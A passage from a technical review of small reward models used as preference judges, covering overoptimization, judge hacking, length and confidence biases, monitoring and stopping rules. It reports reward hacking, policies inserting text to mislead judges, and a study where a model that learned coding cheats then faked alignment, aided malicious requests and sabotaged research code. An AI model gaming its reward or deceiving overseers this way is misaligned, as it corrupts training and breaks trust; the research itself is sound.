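The overlap measures how far the teachers' errors push the student further in the direction of its own errors. A more capable student needs a smaller overlap to improve. If the teachers are right about 70% and 63% of the time (a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4), a student that is right 80% of the time (a₀ = 0.8) improves if the overlap is below 0.09. For a student that is right 90% of the time (a₀ = 0.95), the limit is about 0.02.

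Geng and colleagues show that in high dimensions most teachers' errors are nearly unrelated to the student's. Language models' errors may be more closely related, because the models learn from similar text. If a ranker and a policy both favour fluent answers over correct ones, training on the ranker's labels strengthens that bias in the policy.

### What small judges fail to learn

More training data might make up for a judge's small size. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested this by training judges of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as labels. They then measured the judges on three kinds of test:

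- **Adversarial tests** contain answers that read well but are off topic, incomplete or factually wrong. Judges of all three sizes kept improving as the data grew.
- **Objective tests** have a known right answer, in areas such as code, maths and science. The smallest judge failed to improve on any of the six. The 7-billion-parameter judge improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all six.
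- **Subjective tests** ask which answer people or GPT-4 preferred. More data brought no steady improvement at any size.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Their judges relied less on length and formatting as they trained, but GPT-4 and Chatbot Arena voters still favored longer, richer answers. A judge can therefore get better at judging content without scoring higher on such a test.

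The effect of size remains after further training. The table shows the accuracy of two of the judges after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 800,000 ordinary preference pairs, with an adjustment for style. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Test | 7 billion (%) | 72 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors planted in chat answers | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Polished answers that are wrong or off topic | 85.7 | 87.5 |
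| Maths solutions (RM-Bench) | 80.4 | 86.2 |
| Questions across many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 70.3 | 79.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.6 | 63.8 |

A judge ten times as large was hardly better at spotting planted flaws, but it was much better on pairs that required knowledge of the subject. Even the largest judge was right on fewer than two-thirds of the graduate-level science pairs. A small judge can probably learn to reject irrelevant or careless answers, but more preference data is unlikely to teach it graduate-level chemistry.

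Applying this to PairRM takes some extrapolation, since the smallest WorldPM judge is almost four times its size. The training data also matters. The smallest Skywork judge matched a much larger Skywork judge on maths, so a small model that fails to learn to judge maths from forum votes may still be able to learn it from other data.

Accuracy against human labels can hide these differences. When Afzali and colleagues increased their annotator from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, its average agreement with people rose only from 62.5% to 65.7%. They conclude that picking the better of two answers is simple enough for a small model. That may be true for chat replies and summaries, but people's choices in such datasets often depend on things other than hard facts.

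WorldPM also found a judge relying on a surface feature, the length of the answer. Early in training, the judge was right 82% of the time when users had preferred the longer answer and 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, its accuracy stayed about the same in the first case and slowly rose in the second. A judge trained on too little data may therefore still rely heavily on length.

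### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

For best-of-n sampling, a developer can reasonably pick the judge with the highest benchmark score, but accuracy is a less reliable guide to how well a judge will train a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, and Liu and colleagues found that judges with higher RM-Bench scores picked better code and maths answers.

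*RewardBench 2* describes 17 training runs that started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model but used different judges. The runs used PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. Before these runs, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

| Judges | Benchmark score | Policy after training | Best of 16, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
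| Two built on Tülu, unfamiliar prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The judges built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best answers in best-of-16 sampling, but training with them barely improved the policy. Among the nine judges in the top row, a gap of almost 19 benchmark points had practically no effect on the result. Accuracy mattered mainly among the lowest-scoring judges, where very bad ones noticeably harmed the policy.

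The large effect of origins here is surprising, because Tülu and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. PairRM improved Mistral despite having a completely different base, so a shared origin is not essential, at least with DPO. A shared origin may still explain part of ArmoRM's advantage over PairRM in Meng and colleagues' runs, since ArmoRM and the policy both derive from Llama-3-8B.

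*RewardBench 2* also found that judges slightly favour answers from their own base model. This does not seem to explain the training results, because every answer in a run comes from the same policy.

**Reward variance** measures how widely a judge's scores are spread over the policy's own answers. Suppose two judges put five answers in the same, correct order. One scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The other scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. Both are 100% accurate, but the variance is 0.08 for the first judge and 0.0002 for the second. Reinforcement learning responds more strongly to answers whose scores are far from the average, so the second judge's scores change the policy more slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance shrinks, the minimum time to reach a given improvement grows.

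The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and defined true quality by ArmoRM's scores. The training signals came from five imperfect judges, ArmoRM itself, and an artificial judge that kept ArmoRM's order but moved its scores closer together. The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data.

| Property of the judge | Correlation with the gain |
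|---|---|
| Variance on the policy's answers | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.94 |

The squeezed judge was always right but trained the policy more slowly than judges that were right on 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers. Some imperfect judges beat ArmoRM in the first few passes. The negative correlations do not show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only seven signals, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow. The advantage of an inaccurate judge was also temporary, since true quality levelled off earlier and could then fall.

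High variance in a judge's scores does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with public judges, training on the judge with the most widely spread scores produced the largest gain in that judge's own reward, but true quality did not improve correspondingly because the judge had low accuracy. The best judge also depended on the policy, because a judge can separate one model's answers clearly but give another model's answers nearly equal scores.

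Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies trained with moderately accurate judges performed best. The policies were small T5 language models, and the judges were built on Longformer, an encoder like PairRM's, and scored answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The judge that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate judge for relevance and completeness, which fits Razin and colleagues' account. Its rewards for factuality were less variable, which doesn't fit that account.

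The measurements behind the paradox are weak because Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with other reward models, which were right only 70% to 78% of the time. A policy trained with the most accurate judge would look worse than it was if it improved in ways those models could not detect.

How much of this applies to a PairRM loop depends on the loss. A narrow spread of scores doesn't affect DPO with hard labels, but it weakens SPPO's updates. GRPO's rescaling offsets the narrow spread but also amplifies noise.

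## How training exploits the judge's errors, and how to notice

An answer can win a comparison because it is better or because the judge overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. The share of a winner's lead that is real is then, on average:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

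When one answer leads another in the judge's scores, the share of that lead that reflects real quality is, on average, the variance in quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the judge's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula for the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, the policy's answers might vary widely in quality (variance 1), and the judge might make small errors because the answers resemble its training data (variance 0.25), so 80% of the lead would be real. Later, when the answers are closer in quality (variance 0.25) and less like the judge's training data (error variance 1), only 20% would be.

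Independent errors of this kind slow progress but can't reverse it. Quality falls when the errors are all in the same direction. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It keeps rewarding length even after the policy's answers are so long that more length no longer helps. They think such failures on unfamiliar text cause most of the decline they measured.

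### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings to trace the decline would have cost too much. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices for about 90,000 pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small judge and tracked the score the large model gave the policy's outputs.

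With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n sampling: true score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the judge's errors later reduce it. The table gives an example for best-of-n with a = 0.5 and b = 0.125. The number of samples comes from the exact formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

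| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples per prompt | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true score peaks at 4 nats and falls back to its starting value at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

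With the same constants, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at d = 20, or about 400 nats. Each method has its own constants in practice, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL divergence for the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for another. Picking the best of five answers, as Snorkel does, adds only 0.8 nats of KL divergence, but DPO can then push the policy much further.

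Larger judges had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. When trained against a judge with 12 million parameters, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the judge's score and the true score was also about the same, even though the larger policy was 500 times the size of the judge. The larger policy gained less from training, but only because it started out better.

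*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model. Their quality, measured by win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, follows the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization.

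### Small model judges graded by stronger ones

Studies from 2026 repeat this design with current models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses the large open model gpt-oss-120b as the true judge. It trains judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on that model's scores, then uses them to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

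The same happened with a pairwise judge of 8 billion parameters that agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90% of test pairs. Of these experiments, this is the closest match to a PairRM loop, although the judge is 20 times PairRM's size and the training used GRPO. A pairwise format may make the exploitation worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a policy learning maths exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it read only one, because its choice between two solutions depended on things other than correctness.

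The damage is clearest on maths problems with known answers, because solutions can be checked without a second judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths with GRPO and no KL penalty. The judges were general-purpose models that were given one solution at a time and classified its final answer as correct or incorrect.

| Judge | Policy size | Correct answers, before and after (%) | Answers the judge accepted, before and after (%) |
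|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 61 → 47 | not recorded |

(The figures cover 150 training steps.)

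No combination of judge and policy clearly improved accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its lack of clear improvement. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with correct rewards.

Accuracy in these runs either stayed flat or fell from the start, unlike Gao and colleagues' curves, which rise and then fall. A developer can't count on a safe early phase when the judge is poor at the task.

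The results for creative writing are milder. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the reference and reports its verdicts as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. On average, policies ended training 60 points below their peak when their judges only named a winner, and 130 points below when their judges reasoned first. Both losses are small next to the total gains, since the best policies reached ratings above 1,700. But the reference judge belongs to the same model family as the other judges, so it may share their errors and miss some of the decline.

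### Does a larger gap between policy and judge make it worse?

PairRM is far smaller than the models it trained, and the evidence is mixed on whether more capable policies exploit a weak judge's errors sooner. Under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Smaller policies were still near their peak when training ended at about step 460. Gao and colleagues, however, found that policy size had almost no effect.

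Wang compared pairs of runs in which the judge with the larger size advantage over its policy was the less accurate one. One judge was 6.3 times the size of its policy, and the other was more accurate but only 4.9 times the size of its policy. The first took an average of 26 steps to be fooled by half of the wrong answers it had previously rejected, while the more accurate one took 90. This suggests that how quickly a judge is fooled depends more on its accuracy than on the size gap, but with 12 combinations Wang could not separate the two effects statistically.

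Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy. By the end of training, it accepted 99% of wrong answers, but a judge the same size as the policy accepted 98%, so the smaller size did no visible extra harm. When Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge directly by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. For a developer, the ranker's error rate on the policy's answers matters more than its size relative to the policy.

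### Where a compact ranker is blind

**Text past the input limit.** At four characters per token, PairRM's limit of 412 tokens per answer is about 1,650 characters. The table compares this limit with the average answer lengths that Wu and colleagues published.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Estimated tokens | Share of an average answer within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 1,676 | 419 | 98% |
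| SPPO on Llama-3, round 3 | 2,066 | 517 | 80% |
| SPPO on Mistral, round 3 | 2,163 | 541 | 76% |
| Snorkel's DPO, round 3 | 2,736 | 684 | 60% |
| IPO on Mistral, round 3 | 2,760 | 690 | 60% |

PairRM probably never processed the last quarter to two-fifths of a typical answer from the trained Mistral models. This inference assumes that the runs kept the default limit and that answers to the training prompts were about as long as answers to the test prompts. At five characters per token, the limit would be 2,060 characters, enough for nearly all of an average SPPO answer but only three-quarters of an average Snorkel answer.

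DPO trains the policy to favour the whole winning answer over the whole losing one, including any text the ranker didn't read. Training can therefore make a false conclusion at the end of a long winning answer more likely, even if the ranker never read it. The ranker may also fail to penalise a missing conclusion. In Wang's experiment, the judge with 0.6 billion parameters accepted 97% of wrong solutions that had stopped mid-answer because they reached the length limit.

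**Claims the judge can't check.** In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that uses the same DeBERTa-v3-large encoder as PairRM. On school maths, that model did no better than chance at choosing between right and wrong solutions of similar length. Stronger judges miss errors too. In Wang's study, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out how many pictures three children each drew (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wrong answers like this one look just like right ones, so a developer who skims the outputs for strange text will not find them.

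Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour a confident tone by putting phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the hedge. When the hedge was on the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on these judgments will learn to stop expressing doubt, even when doubt is warranted. Removing the part of each model's internal representation that tracks hedging reduced the bias against hedged answers in all five.

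**Unfamiliar inputs.** A judge learns from one set of answers, but during policy training it must grade new answers that keep changing. The creative-writing judges learned from stories that people had posted on Reddit. By the time one 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A pairwise judge sees only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that nearly all the others start the same way. Policies can also learn to insert text that serves only to mislead the judge, and this text sometimes misleads much larger judges too.

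### Whether a learned shortcut spreads

A bad habit learned in training would be a limited problem if it appeared only on the training prompts. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested whether such a habit spreads further. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The rewards came from the answer key and were never wrong, but a model could earn all of them by either solving the problems or always choosing A.

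On new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. After training on shuffled questions, it got 67% right. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Many of the models that took the shortcut could still do the maths. By one measure, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the correct number and then picked a wrong option on 66% of questions.

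The habit also carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic, management and other fields, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers also gave it a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This test used only one prompt, but it shows that a habit of choosing A can produce harmful choices without any preference for harm.

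Training for another 200 steps on shuffled questions repaired some models. Others looked better on maths than on other questions, and two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the non-maths questions. A model retrained on clean data therefore needs testing on tasks outside that data.

A ranker can create the same ambiguity. If nearly all the winning answers to medical questions are both accurate and free of warnings, the policy may learn to be accurate or to leave out warnings, and you can't tell which from its training reward. Mishra and colleagues used an extreme case in which the shortcut always worked. A ranker's preferences are usually less consistent, so the effect should be weaker.

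In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that cheating on coding tests can spread to worse behaviour. They used extra training documents or instructions to teach a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious requests and tried to sabotage research code. Chat-style safety training corrected its behaviour in chats but left problems in tasks where it acted as an agent. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

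That result depended on a model that knew about the cheats, tasks that rewarded them, and a context that made them count as wrongdoing. The same kind of spread seems less likely in a chat model that drifts towards longer and more confident answers under PairRM, because nothing marks those answers as cheating. However, the published PairRM runs did not test for it.

### Monitoring a run

The policy's score from the training judge rises whether or not the policy is improving, so a developer needs measurements that don't depend on that judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the best moment to stop training without known answers. A few imperfect signals can help narrow down when that is, though.

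**Tasks with checkable answers** are the most reliable test, even if the product will never do maths. The test set needs to be large. When accuracy is near 40%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 5 points with 200 problems and about 2 points with GSM8K's 1,319. A developer should measure accuracy on both randomly sampled answers and the policy's single most likely answer to each problem, because the two can change by different amounts. In one of Wang's runs, accuracy on sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, while accuracy on the most likely answers rose by 3.5, which could be chance. The policy had become more consistent without clearly getting better at maths.

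**A second judge from another model family** can evaluate tasks without known answers. It should compare each checkpoint with the starting model on prompts that training did not use. When training exploits the ranker's errors, the model's win rate rises under the ranker but stays flat or falls under the second judge, as with the IPO model that PairRM ranked highest and GPT-4 ranked lowest.

The second judge will miss some errors. Wang gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly affected the Llama judge, but some that had fooled the stronger ones affected it too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a Llama-3.1-8B policy learned to mislead its 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. GPT-4.1 came from another model family and had a different prompt, but it still preferred the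 policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

Small samples can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a second judge compared 80 pairs of stories and picked the expected winner in 42, which is consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a clear advantage. Using 400 pairs would reduce the margin of error to about 5 percentage points.

**Plots of length and KL divergence** don't require a judge. A sudden rise in either shows when to look more closely, but neither has a universal danger level. The policy was substantially exploiting Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge at a KL divergence of 5 to 7 nats, while a larger policy did the same to the 7-billion-parameter judge at 14 to 16. In the creative-writing runs, the weakest restraint on the policy produced the highest rating from the reference judge. It also helps to plot the share of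 answers with the same opening line, which would have exposed the repetitive stories.

**A small human audit** finds faults that automatic measures miss. In the GPT-4.1 case, the researchers found the same trick in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected, so reading ten would have been enough to notice it. An audit of 100 pairs per round could take half at random and half from pairs on which the two judges disagree. Readers should see the full answers, including any text past the ranker's limit, but not which checkpoint wrote each one. With so few pairs, the audit can reveal new faults but can't measure small changes in quality.

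These signals can be combined into a stopping rule, which the developer should write down before training:

1. Save every checkpoint and measure the starting model first.
2. Stop if accuracy on checkable tasks falls more than two standard errors below the best value so far.
3. Stop if the second judge no longer prefers the new checkpoint to the previous one.
4. Stop if the audit finds a new fault in more than a few answers.
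5. Go back to the last checkpoint that passed, and test it once on prompts and a judge that played no part in the choice.

The second step alone would have worked well on Wu and colleagues' Mistral runs. Two standard errors on GSM8K is about 3.8 points, so the rule would have kept the first round of IPO, the second of DPO and the third of SPPO. Each was its method's best round by length-controlled win rate under GPT-4 evaluation. Three runs examined in hindsight prove little, but the check takes almost no effort.

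### Ensembles and retraining

Several rankers together are harder to fool than one, provided they make different mistakes. If k rankers have equally large errors and any two of them have an error correlation of c, averaging their scores leaves this share of the error variance:

remaining share = c + (1 − c) / k

Averaging four rankers with unrelated errors would cut the error variance to 25% of a single ranker's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the variance would fall only to 70%, and adding more rankers could not bring it below 60%. Rankers trained on the same preference data probably have highly correlated errors. For example, five copies of PairRM trained with different random seeds would all have learned from data that favours confident answers.

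*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) lists ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization. Fein and colleagues add that an ensemble cannot single out and remove one particular bias. At the prices quoted earlier for a small scorer, judging a round of 200,000 pairs with five small rankers would cost roughly $60 to $730, still less than using one large judge. The harder part is finding five good small rankers with different origins.

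Retraining the ranker on the policy's new answers addresses the cause more directly, because those answers become part of its training data. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If a developer divides the total distance d into k equal stretches and trains a new judge before each, the true score rises by b × d × log k. With a = 0.5, b = 0.125 and d = 10, the score is 2.1 with a single judge and 3.5 with three successive judges. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new judge is as good on its stretch as the first judge was on the first stretch. The estimate doesn't apply to Snorkel's three rounds, because PairRM stayed the same throughout.

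The new labels have to come from people or a stronger judge, because a ranker trained on its own judgments learns nothing about its mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. At three minutes per comparison, 2,000 labels take 100 hours each round. Fewer labels may be enough for an existing ranker, because it only needs adjusting.

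Collecting more comparisons of the original policy's answers is a poor substitute for labelling the changed policy's answers. Aouad and colleagues trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They found that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 11%. All their answers came from one fixed model, so this rule doesn't show how much labels on a changed policy's answers would add.

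Kenton and colleagues tried a different remedy: a second copy of the policy criticizes each solution before the judge decides. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with known answers as the reward, and accuracy stayed high for much longer as training went on. The critic needed a word limit because otherwise it won by writing at length. PairRM has no obvious way to use such criticism, since it was trained to compare answers, not to follow an argument about them. A developer who wants this protection needs a judge that can read and reason, which gives up much of the saving that made a small ranker attractive.

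## Which style preferences reach the trained model

A ranker that slightly prefers bullet points can produce a policy that uses them in nearly every answer, or one that uses them hardly more than before. The classic training objective predicts how much of the ranker's preference the policy should acquire, and real runs can be compared with that prediction.

### How much of a bonus should arrive

Suppose the judge adds a bonus b to the score of any answer that has a certain feature, such as a list. If the judge would otherwise score the answers equally, the optimum of KL-penalised training is:

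odds of the feature after training = odds before × exp(b / β)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. The result follows from the shape of the optimal policy, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative of the objective to zero:

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y) / β + constant

Subtracting one answer's equation from another's removes the constant. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image models, writes the optimum in this form, as a ratio between two outputs. If two answers differ only in the feature, their scores differ by b, and training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(b/β).

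A bonus of 0.5 is a mild preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with this bonus picks an answer with the feature over an equally good one without it 62% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of the feature by 1.65 when β = 1 and by 148 when β = 0.1.

If each round takes the previous round's policy as its reference model, the factors multiply. Three rounds give a factor of exp(3b/β), which for b = 0.5 is 4.5 at β = 1 and about 3.3 million at β = 0.1. Three full rounds with a reset reference are equivalent to one round with a third of the KL penalty. The table shows the share of answers with the feature at the optimum, also for b = 0.5.

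| Share before training | β = 1, one round | β = 1, three rounds | β = 0.1, one round | β = 0.1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 33% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 62% | 82% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that training uses the judge's scores or probabilities. Snorkel's loop uses hard labels, so when two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus always decides the label. The size of the bonus still matters when the answers differ in quality, because a larger bonus reverses more labels that would otherwise be correct.

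Real training usually stops far from this optimum because a round makes only a few hundred small updates. The policy also learns only from the answers it samples, and it cannot adjust each answer's probability separately because all the probabilities depend on the same weights.

A very small β can cause a different problem, in which the model gives the same answer every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this qualitative prediction for rewards that mark each answer as valid or invalid. The ideal policy spreads its probability over all the valid answers, but a real language model may be unable to represent that distribution. It can easily learn to write a single valid answer token by token, and a weak KL penalty makes training more likely to settle on that solution. If the prediction holds in a style-biased run, one format would take over even if the judge's bonus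 for it is small.

### From preference data to the judge

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured how length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect the judgments of four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three large chat models. To isolate each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. People also compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair.

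On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which is not much better than the roughly 50% expected by chance. This is partly due to the test, since the two versions in each pair were meant to have the same content and people may have had only weak preferences between them.

The average also covers very different results:

- **Structure.** The judges picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases.
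- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They often picked an answer full of broad claims over a specific one.
- **Length.** The judges picked the padded version 60.1% of the time.
- **Flattery.** People picked the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. The chat models picked it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

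The reward models were all trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of its pairs for the same features. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified these small preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

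These correlations cannot prove that the data caused the bias, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested for causation in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, then added back a few pairs in which the formatted version always won. They trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on each mixture and measured how often it picked the formatted version when two answers differed only in formatting.

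| Biased pairs added | Picked bold text (%) | Picked a list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14%, about 100 pairs | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35%, about 250 pairs | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70%, about 500 pairs | 88.0 | 77.5 |

(Each column comes from a separate set of judges.)

About 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists. A ranker's training data can therefore look balanced and still teach it a strong preference for a format, especially if that format is rare elsewhere in the data.

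In PairRM's training data, the preferred answers are longer on average. They average 198 words in UltraFeedback, compared with 175 for the others, and 192 in a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 160. UltraFeedback had weaker format biases than the other datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, perhaps because GPT-4 graded truthfulness, honesty and other qualities separately before the scores were combined.

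Pairwise judging does not prevent style preferences. In the same study, a pairwise judge based on Llama-3-8B picked the version with bold text 97% of the time, the version with a list 93.5% and the version with emojis 70.5%. A pointwise judge on the same base model picked them 95.5%, 68.5% and 15% of the time. The two judges may differ in other ways, so the judging format may not be the cause of these differences.

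The OpenAssistant reward model, which uses the same encoder as PairRM, performed at chance when choosing between right and wrong solutions to school maths problems that were about equally long. When Fein and colleagues padded the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 and left the wrong ones at about 184, it picked the correct ones at a high rate. It had learned to reward length, and looked competent only because the correct solutions were now longer. Several newer judges, whose developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, sometimes picked a short wrong solution over a long correct one.

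**Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues also added a suggested answer to the user's message, using only questions the judge could otherwise answer correctly. The table shows how often the judge then sided with the user.

| Judge | User suggests a wrong answer (%) | User suggests the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa-v3-large | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion | 43.1 | 84.0 |
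| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The judge with PairRM's encoder sided with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. An 8-billion-parameter judge accepted wrong suggestions almost as often, so size alone does not explain the result. PairRM may behave differently because it was trained on different data and processes two answers together.

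### A liking for a model family's style

Fein and colleagues also tested whether judges give higher scores to answers that sound like a particular language model. They used 4,800 answers and ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each answer, they compared the text's likelihood under each model with its median likelihood under the other nine. Text that is unusually likely under a Qwen model, for example, counts as Qwen-like. They then compared these results with each judge's scores.

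The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, or roughly 1% of the variation in how a judge ranks answers. For individual language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative, which is 4% to 16% of the variation. The 8-billion-parameter judges were affected about as much as the two smaller ones.

Style and quality are hard to separate here, because if one family writes better answers, a judge that ranks only on quality will also favour answers that resemble that family's. The correlation is also not the same as a bonus b, so the exp(b/β) formula cannot use it to predict how the policy will change.

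All five answers in Snorkel's loop come from the same Mistral model, which removes most of the style differences between model families. A judge could still favour whichever answer sounds most like GPT-4, and several rounds could push the policy toward that style. Fein and colleagues trained no policies, so their study doesn't show whether this happens. A developer could check by measuring how likely the policy's answers are under several other models before and after training.

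### From the judge to the policy

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies either, so their results for jargon and vagueness cover only the judge's biases. Other researchers have traced biases toward formatting, length and flattery from the judge to a trained model.

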